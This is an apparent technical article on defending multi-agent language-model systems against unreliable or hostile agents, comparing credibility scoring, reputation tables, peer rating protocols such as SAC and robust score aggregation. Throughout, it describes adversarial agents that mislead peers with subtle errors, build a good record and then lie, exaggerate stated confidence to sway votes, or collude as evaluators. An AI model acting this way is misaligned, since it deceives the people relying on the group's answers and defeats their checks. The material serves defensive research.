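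(1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M, which gives M ≤ (m + log₂ n)/log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

If the best agent makes 10 mistakes, a group of seven makes at most 30 and a group of a thousand makes at most 48. The bound doesn't require the agents to be independent, calibrated or honest, and it holds even if all but one are hostile.

The factor of 2.41 is a worst case, but it is large. A variant picks one agent's answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and multiplies the weight of each wrong agent by 0.9 instead of 0.5. The variant's expected number of mistakes is at most 1.05m + 10 ln n. If the best of seven agents makes 100 mistakes, this limit is about 125, compared with 247 for the original version.

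The algorithm ignores stated confidence, so it cannot use an agent's ability to tell which questions it finds hard. Two agents that are each right 60% of the time get the same weight, even if one can always tell when it is right and the other never can. A correction map would give the first agent a decisive vote on the questions it knows, but it would also leave the group exposed if that agent misstated its confidence.

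### Credibility learned from a judge

The weighted majority algorithm needs the right answer after every question. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, replace it with a language model that judges the group's work. Each agent has a credibility score that starts at, say, 0.5. After each question, the judge gives the group's answer a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The score then changes by the rule

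new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × r),

where η sets the speed of learning. An agent that steers the group to a wrong answer loses credibility, while one that argued against that answer and had little influence on it loses little.

The main experiments used five small open models, three of them instructed to mislead the others with subtle errors. A coordinator model read their answers, with or without the credibility scores, and wrote the final answer. The scores raised accuracy on school mathematics from 65% to 75.5% for one set of Qwen2.5 agents and from 23% to 43% for one set of Llama 3.2 agents. They helped in all but one of the reported comparisons of this kind. On a four-option multiple-choice test of mathematics and statistics, accuracy with the scores stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were hostile, which is only about 6 points above guessing. Without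 the scores, the same group never exceeded 24%.

A plain majority vote did better than credibility scoring on school mathematics, even though most agents were hostile. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the judge made errors when dividing credit for long calculations, and that some hostile agents switched to the right answer during the discussion. When they replaced the judge, GPT-4o mini, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the accuracy of the Qwen agents on school mathematics fell by 54%. They acknowledge that a judge capable of scoring the agents reliably may also be able to answer the questions itself.

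### Records for each subject and situation

An agent can be reliable in one subject and poor in another. *Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps a table of how well each model has done on each type of task. A committee of language models grades earlier answers from −100 to 100 and states how uncertain each grade is, and the table holds the running averages. For a new question, several models answer independently. An aggregator model then reads the answers alongside each model's past grades and writes a combined answer.

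The combined answer scored higher than all nine single models on eight of nine kinds of science question, beating the best of them by 1.4 to 6.2 points. On biology, the ninth kind, it scored lower than eight of the nine models. The models disagreed widely on biology, and none of them scored much above 50.

The amount of history mattered more than the strength of the aggregator. When the table was based on a single round of grading, the combined answer was worse than the average single model's, so an unreliable record can be worse than none. Results kept improving with more rounds, up to the most that Yao and colleagues tried. A vote weighted by the agents' confidence improved on the average single model by 3.7%, a plain majority vote by 5.0%, and the table by 13.0%. Debates gave improvements of 11% to 11.4% but used nearly three times as much text.

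Language models assigned all of these grades, and similar graders built the table, so the method may partly fit the graders' preferences. It still beat voting with four other, smaller graders. The comparison with voting also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the aggregator, unlike a vote, can combine parts of several answers.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, make the record more specific still. Their system, R²-MAD, is meant for cases where most agents begin with the same wrong answer. Each agent stores its past debates, including what every peer answered and whether it was right. During a new debate, it retrieves the stored cases that most resemble the current situation. Agent i then estimates the reliability of peer j as

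c = Σ_k sim_k × correct_k / Σ_k sim_k,

where sim_k is the similarity between the peer's present answer and the one it gave in case k, and correct_k is 1 if that earlier answer was right and 0 if not. Suppose three retrieved cases have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the peer was right in the first and last. Its reliability is 1.4/2.2 = 0.64.

The agent sees a peer's answer labelled "high confidence" if the peer's corrected confidence is above 0.55, "low confidence" if it is below 0.45, and without a label if it is in between. Jin and colleagues report consistent gains over single agents and earlier forms of debate on mathematics, economics, engineering and questions about common misconceptions. They also prove, in a model of debate, that giving m mistaken agents a weight α below 1 slows the group's drift to their answer from a rate proportional to m to one proportional to αm, which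 delays the error but does not rule it out.

A peer can easily get either label by chance. If an agent retrieved five equally similar cases, a peer that was right in three would get "high confidence" and one that was right in two "low confidence", so a peer that guesses on yes/no questions would get each label half the time. The retrieval rule also favours debates in which the retrieving agent ended up right. Its peers were probably right more often than usual in those debates, so the estimates of their accuracy may be too high.

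### What happens when the record runs out

All these methods require a record of which past answers were right. Benchmarks include the correct answers, but in practice a group mostly gets questions nobody knows the answer to. Some answers are easy to check, for example by running a program's tests, and forecasts can be checked once the outcome is known. For other tasks, someone has to verify a sample of answers. The sample must include hard questions, because a record built only from questions that are easy to check will overstate how reliable the agents are on the others.

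More detailed accuracy records need more data. Suppose a developer wants histogram maps with ten bins for each combination of five agents, three rounds of debate and four subjects. That makes 600 bins, and 100 answers in each would require 60,000 verified replies. Each question yields 15 replies, one per agent per round, so this takes 4,000 questions, and many more if most stated confidences fall in the top bins. Platt scaling replaces the 600 bins with 60 curves that have two parameters each.

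If a new agent gets a corrected confidence of 0.5 on yes/no questions, its log-odds weight is zero until it has a record. If the weighted majority algorithm halves an agent's weight after each mistake, an agent that has made ten mistakes has a weight of 1/1,024, and a newcomer with a weight of 1 would outvote a thousand such agents. The newcomer should start with a weight no higher than that of the established agents. Any generous starting value also lets an agent with a bad record regain influence by returning under a new name, so the group needs identities that agents can't change at will.

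The record can also become out of date if a provider replaces the agent's model or a developer edits its instructions. Roundtable Policy's table stays fixed once the group starts answering questions, so it would not reflect such a change. A record limited to the last 50 answers would adapt faster, but its estimates would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points for an agent that is 60% accurate.

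### Agents that earn trust in order to use it

An agent can build a good record honestly and then use it to pass off a lie, like the attackers that answered correctly during the warm-up in the experiments by Abedini and colleagues. Correction maps stop the simplest version of this. If an agent has given 100 answers at 0.70 and then states 0.99, it has no record at that level, and a careful program would use its overall accuracy of 70% instead. But a patient agent can build a record at 0.99 first. It might state 0.99 only on the easiest 60 of 300 questions, get all 60 right, and answer the rest carelessly at lower confidence. With the two imaginary answers added, its corrected confidence at 0.99 is 0.98 and its weight is 4.11. It can then state 0.99 for a lie and outweigh four peers with a proven accuracy of 70%, although its own overall accuracy may be poor.

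The attacker also loses little weight after the lie. Suppose an agent has been right on 198 of 200 answers at 0.99, which gives it a weight of 4.60. One false answer lowers the weight to 4.19, and ten in a row lower it to 2.80, still enough to outvote three peers at 0.70. The weighted majority algorithm reacts faster, since ten mistakes divide a weight by 1,024. But it penalizes honest mistakes just as much, and an attacker can still win the question that matters. If an attacker has made no mistakes and six peers have made three each, the attacker has a weight of 1 against 0.75 for all six together, so its first lie wins. The bound on the group's mistakes still holds, because it limits only how many there are, regardless of how much harm each one does.

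The problem is worse with several such agents. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, give the example of ten agents, of which three with high reputations submit the same wrong answer and outvote the other seven. This can happen without extreme records: with log-odds weights, three agents with a proven accuracy of 0.95 have a combined weight of 8.8, while seven with a proven accuracy of 0.75 have 7.7.

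MiniRep, a system by Zhang and colleagues, bases an agent's weight only partly on its past reputation. It lowers the weight if a small language model judges the present answer to be poor, if the answer disagrees with most of the others, or if a classifier finds signs of manipulation. It also caps the total weight of agents that run on the same model, since their agreement is weak evidence. On MATH, MiniRep scored 62.0% on average under attack, against 54.4% for the best of seven other methods, and it beat all seven in 84 of 112 attack settings. Some of the attacks used agents that first built a reputation. On the other tasks, the results without attackers were mixed. Zhang and colleagues assume that the system knows which agents share a model, but an agent's operator could misreport this. They also designed the defence around the same list of attacks that they tested it on.

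### Why a proper scoring rule does not stop this

A developer could try to discourage lying by rewarding agents according to a proper scoring rule, but an agent may gain more from swaying the group than it loses in score. Suppose an agent estimates that its answer has a 0.70 chance of being right, and two peers each report 0.75 for the other answer. The peers' combined log-odds weight is 2.20, so the agent's answer wins only if it reports more than 0.90. With the logarithmic score, reporting 0.90 instead of 0.70 lowers the agent's expected score by about 0.15. The agent therefore benefits from exaggerating if it values having its answer adopted more than the score it loses.

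Suppose an agent's payoff is λ times its score plus G times the probability P(c) that the group adopts its answer, where c is the confidence it states and q is the confidence it actually has. Under a proper scoring rule, the agent's expected score is highest at c = q, so a tiny exaggeration barely lowers it. If P rises with c, the same exaggeration increases the chance of adoption roughly in proportion to its size. Some exaggeration therefore raises the agent's expected payoff for any positive λ and G.

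With the Brier score, the size of the exaggeration follows from simple calculus. Overstating by c − q costs λ(c − q)² on average. If each extra 0.1 of confidence raises the chance of adoption by 0.1k, the best report is

c = q + Gk/(2λ), up to a maximum of 1.

With λ = 1, G = 0.5 and k = 1, an agent that believes 0.70 states 0.95. Raising λ to 10 reduces the exaggeration to 0.025, so a large enough penalty can make small incentives harmless. But to choose λ, the developer has to know roughly how much the agent could gain, and G may be very large for a single question that an attacker has waited for. The Brier penalty for one answer cannot exceed λ. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, but it is finite for any stated confidence short of certainty. The log-odds vote above requires one only a little higher than 0.90.

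The other way to reduce the exaggeration is to lower k, so that stating higher confidence gives the agent less influence. At k = 0 the agent has no reason to exaggerate, but the group no longer uses its stated confidence.

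## Scoring a peer's answer instead of trusting its stated confidence

Agents can score their peers' answers themselves, so a group that ignores stated confidence does not need to use a plain majority vote. A sender cannot raise these receiver-side scores by stating higher confidence.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee and colleagues built the Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC) protocol on this idea and tested it against CP-WBFT. SAC's two settings are F, the number of unreliable neighbours an agent should be able to withstand, and T, the number of rounds.

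1. Each agent answers the question and rates its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours, the agents it can communicate with.
3. It rates each neighbour's answer on the same scale.
4. It lists the neighbours it rated below itself and discards the F lowest of them, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. It reads the remaining answers next to the ratings it gave them, and revises or keeps its own answer. It then rates the result and goes back to step 2.

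Suppose F is 3 and an agent rates its own answer 0.7 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Four of the neighbours' answers are below 0.7, so the agent discards the lowest three and reads the ones it rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If it had rated its own answer 0.3, it would have discarded only the answer rated 0.2. An agent that gives its own answer a low rating therefore reads more of its neighbours' answers.

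The rating prompt tells the model to solve the problem step by step, compare its solution with the proposed answer and output only a number, so a model that doesn't reason before replying has nowhere to write its working. The program takes the first number in the reply as the rating. If the model writes its working anyway and begins with "Step 1", the rating is recorded as 1.0.

With n agents and T rounds, SAC needs n(1 + 2T) model calls, because each agent makes one call for its first answer, then one to rate and one to revise in each round. Seven agents and six rounds need 91 calls, compared with seven for a plain vote. This assumes that an agent rates all the answers in one call, but the published prompt rates one answer at a time. Rating them that way in a fully connected group would take 350 calls.

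### The condition on the network

If agents discard messages, a group can split into parts that no longer influence each other. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be (F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate sets of agents, at least one set has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own set. If two sets settled on different answers and no member of either had more than F neighbours outside its set, every member could discard all outside messages and the sets would stay split. In an (F + 1)-robust network, at least one member hears from at least F + 1 outsiders and can discard only F of them.

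A fully connected network of seven agents is 4-robust. The smaller of any two non-overlapping sets of agents has at most three members, so each member has at least four neighbours outside its set. No network of seven agents is more robust, so F can be at most 3. Most of the experiments reached this limit with one adversary and two weak honest agents.

The condition guarantees that at least one agent's answer can still reach every other agent, directly or through others, after the filtering. It also ensures that a reliable agent keeps only answers it rates at least as high as the lowest rating it gives to any reliable agent's answer. Lee and colleagues state this limit for all agents, but the argument works only for reliable ones. A weak agent that rates itself 0.1 will keep an adversary's answer that it rates 0.2, even if it rates every reliable agent's answer 0.8.

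Neither guarantee means that the ratings are accurate. The condition still holds if a reliable agent rates a right answer 0.1 and the adversary's answer 0.9.

The guarantees are also weaker than the classical ones that inspired SAC. In the classical filter, each agent holds a number, discards up to F values above its own and up to F below it, and averages the rest. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012) proves that (2F + 1)-robustness is enough for the agents to agree, while (F + 1)-robustness is necessary. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) adds that for every F there is a 2F-robust network on which the filter fails. When F = 1, that network is 2-robust, which would meet SAC's condition. A network of seven agents can be at most 4-robust, so the classical guarantee covers one bad neighbour and SAC's covers three. SAC can use the weaker condition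 because it discards answers only from the bottom of the list, and because it guarantees only that answers can spread, not that the agents will agree.

Classical filters can help language models agree. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), agents had to agree on a whole number. Without a filter, fully connected groups agreed in six of ten trials when no agent was Byzantine and in two of ten when four were. Filtering restored agreement in fully connected groups, and in other networks the benefit depended on how robust the network was. Unlike SAC, this task doesn't require agents to recognize a right answer.

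### Results against the same false confidence

Lee and colleagues tested SAC with the adversary that had defeated CP-WBFT by always claiming a confidence of 1.0. On the 100 MATH problems, SAC raised the average accuracy of all seven agents by 0.4 to 3.0 points across the three networks, whereas CP-WBFT had lowered it in all three. The table shows results for the fully connected network. "Honest majority" is the share of questions on which the honest agents' most common final answer was right.

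| Questions | Strong agents, SAC (%) | Weak agents, SAC (%) | Honest majority, SAC (%) | Honest majority, CP-WBFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems | 81 → 78 | 26 → 34 | 78.0 | 49.0 |
| 30 commonsense questions | 83 → 82 | 77 → 80 | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| MATH-500 | 68 → 72 | 42 → 55 | 74.6 | 47.2 |
| Five commonsense benchmarks | 53 → 56 | 50 → 50 | 56.3 | 38.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 74 → 67 | 67 → 72 | 76.7 | 0.0 |
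| HMMT-25 | 100 → 93 | – | 93.3 | 10.0 |

SAC agents never see the adversary's stated confidence of 1.0, so it cannot affect them. But the adversary reused answers from other questions, which were probably easy to reject, so the result is weak evidence of how SAC agents would handle plausible wrong answers.

SAC looks less impressive next to simpler methods. On HMMT-25, the honest agents scored 93.3% after six rounds of SAC, while a plain majority vote over the first answers would have scored 100%. On the 100 MATH problems, the honest majority did slightly worse than the average strong agent had done alone. It did better by about 7 points on MATH-500 and by about 4 on the five commonsense benchmarks. Lee and colleagues compared SAC only with CP-WBFT, so it is unclear how much of these gains a plain vote with seven calls would have achieved.

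The results can also depend on when the discussion stops. On RTE, one of the five commonsense benchmarks, the strong agents in the fully connected network started at 79.4%. Their accuracy after each of the six rounds was 69.9%, 77.4%, 69.9%, 78.1%, 68.7% and 79.4%. It was almost 11 points below the starting level after five rounds and back at that level after six.

### Choosing which peers to listen to

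Ratings can also decide whose answers an agent reads. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, ran debates among five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each round, an agent read only the answers of peers with above-average weights, and a majority vote decided the final answer. The researchers compared several ways of setting the weights, and the table gives the average score for each over eight benchmarks, with 100 questions from each benchmark.

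| How agents choose whom to read | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Every agent reads every other | 60.5 |
| Sparse network alone | 62.7 |
| Sparse network, each agent's stated confidence | 62.1 |
| Sparse network, average rating by the other agents | 66.7 |
| Sparse network, half of the trust formula | 66.7 |
| Sparse network, full trust formula | 69.4 |

Choosing by peers' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than choosing by stated confidence, which did no better than the sparse network alone. This is the most direct comparison of the two sources of ratings, but it covers only 800 questions, and all three repetitions used the same ones.

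The full trust formula did best, but it doesn't rate answers. It adapts a formula from the consulting firm McKinsey to give agent i a weight for agent j:

W = C × R × I / S.

C is an estimate of agent i's ability, based on the model's size and the amount of its training data. R is the average confidence that agent i has stated in its own answers, and I is a measure of how much its answers have differed from agent j's. S is the number of debates with other agents that it has missed. As printed, the formula divides by zero in the first round, when no agent has missed any debates.

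The half of the formula that uses only C and R relies on stated confidence, yet it matched peer ratings. The program first clips every stated confidence to between 0.3 and 0.8, which limits an overconfident agent's advantage to a factor of 2.7. C then favours larger models. So stated confidence can be useful when combined with an independent sign of ability, even when it is useless alone.

Sun and colleagues did not test hostile agents. The I term would probably favour a hostile agent that always defends a different answer, because disagreeing raises an agent's weight.

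### Combining the scores of several evaluators

In SAC, one mistaken receiver misjudges every answer it reads. A system can spread this risk by collecting ratings from several agents. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) separates the agents into workers, which answer the question, and evaluators, which score every answer. An evaluator gives each answer 0 to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as whether it invents facts or contradicts itself. For each answer, the system combines the evaluators' five-number score lists with the geometric median, which extends the ordinary median to lists of numbers by finding the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The system then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

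An average would be easier to manipulate. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) prove in *RoPoLL* that a single corrupted judge can bias a panel's average without limit, while their robust alternative tolerates corruption of up to half the panel. On a scale with fixed ends, the bias is limited but can still be large. In one of Jo and Park's examples, eight honest evaluators gave the best answer an average of 88.8 out of 100. A ninth, dishonest evaluator gave it 0, which would have cut the average to 78.9, but the geometric median was 88.2.

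On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, the system scored 71%. Jo and Park report 64% and 50% for two voting schemes in which agents accept or reject a leader's proposal. They did not run those schemes, but assumed that each would accept an answer ranked about a third or half of the way down the list. The evaluators included much stronger models than the workers, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and might have scored higher by answering the questions themselves.

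The protection failed when seven of 15 evaluators were dishonest. Those seven gave full marks to a dishonest worker and zero to all the others, and that worker's answer won. Jo and Park note that the method becomes vulnerable when honest evaluators disagree widely, since the dishonest ones all give identical scores. By Jo and Park's published scores, an ordinary median of the total scores would have withstood this attack, giving the best right answer 66 and the dishonest worker's answer 39.

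In the same example, honest evaluators gave one wrong answer scores ranging from 17 to 94 points. Another wrong answer got a combined score of 83.0 and ranked above two right ones, which got 80.4 and 55.6. A robust method of combining scores can't correct errors that most evaluators share.

### Receivers that judge badly

The receiving agent's score for a peer's answer is another model's judgement, so it can be as badly calibrated as the stated confidence it replaces. Lee and colleagues ask for a calibrated score but don't check it against a record of right answers or adjust it.

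Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, measured how well agents judge each other's answers. They had three agents running on the same model answer each question independently. They then paired the agents in every combination, showed one agent in each pair (the receiver) the other's message, and asked it to answer again. They looked at pairs in which exactly one initial answer was right. With Qwen3-4B on medical exam questions, receivers that saw only the peer's answer corrected their own wrong answers 39% of the time and kept their own right ones 80% of the time. When they saw the peer's full reasoning, they corrected wrong answers 80% of the time but kept right ones only 42% of the time.

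An agent that always keeps its answer, or always copies its peer, would be right in half of these pairs. The receivers were right in 59% when they saw only the answer and 61% when they saw the reasoning. Explanations made them much easier to persuade but barely better at telling right from wrong. Full reasoning helped even less on school mathematics, where they were right in 52%. When Li and colleagues prompted receivers on two benchmarks to verify the message in a structured way, the receivers kept more of their right answers but corrected fewer wrong ones.

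The weak agents in SAC had the same difficulty. On the 100 MATH problems, in the fully connected network, the GPT-3.5 Turbo agents' accuracy rose only from 26% to 34%, although four of their six neighbours were right about 80% of the time. Under CP-WBFT, which makes agents copy more confident neighbours, they reached 49%. An agent that can't solve a problem often can't recognize a correct solution either, especially if the message contains only a final number.

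Lee and colleagues name the overconfident receiver as a key failure of their method, but they did not measure how often it occurs. Suppose an agent shares a misconception with two of its six neighbours, while the other four have the right answer. It rates its own answer and the two matching ones 0.95, and the four right ones 0.2. With F = 3, it discards three of the right answers, leaving two wrong answers at 0.95 and one right answer at 0.2. It will almost certainly keep its mistake. The network condition does not prevent this, because the right answers arrive but the receiver rejects them.

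An agent that favours its own answers would also set a higher threshold for its peers. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) notes that model judges favour their own answers and are influenced by an answer's position and the name of the model that wrote it, so its rankings leave out self-ratings. SAC can't leave them out, because each agent uses its self-rating to decide which neighbours to discard.

### What the receiver cannot check

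Agents judge a peer's answer best when it is easier to check than to find. An agent that failed to find that 7 is a factor of 1,001 can still multiply 7 by 143. But if a peer says that a letter in an archive is dated 1871, and only that peer has read the letter, the others have nothing to check the claim against. Under SAC, they might rate the claim 0.5 and their own guesses 0.7, and the same filter that removes confident liars would then discard the only informed answer.

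The sender's confidence can add information that the receiver lacks. Suppose the receiver gives an answer a 0.60 probability of being right, and the sender has been right 85% of the time when it was this confident. If both judgements are calibrated and err independently, and the answer was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 5.67 = 8.5 to 1, which is a probability of 89%. If the receiver has checked the answer and rates it 0.02, the same confidence from the sender raises the probability to only 10%. The sender's confidence therefore matters less when the receiver can check the answer well.

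The combined figure will be too high if the agents run on the same model and share mistakes. The sender's record also has to include questions of the same kind where it had information the others lacked.

An agent can often send evidence, such as a program's output or the passage it read, instead of a confidence figure. Other agents can then check at least part of its claim rather than take it on trust. They still can't tell whether a passage is genuine unless they can open the document themselves. If they can't, they have to rely on the sender's track record, and an attacker can build up a good one before it lies.
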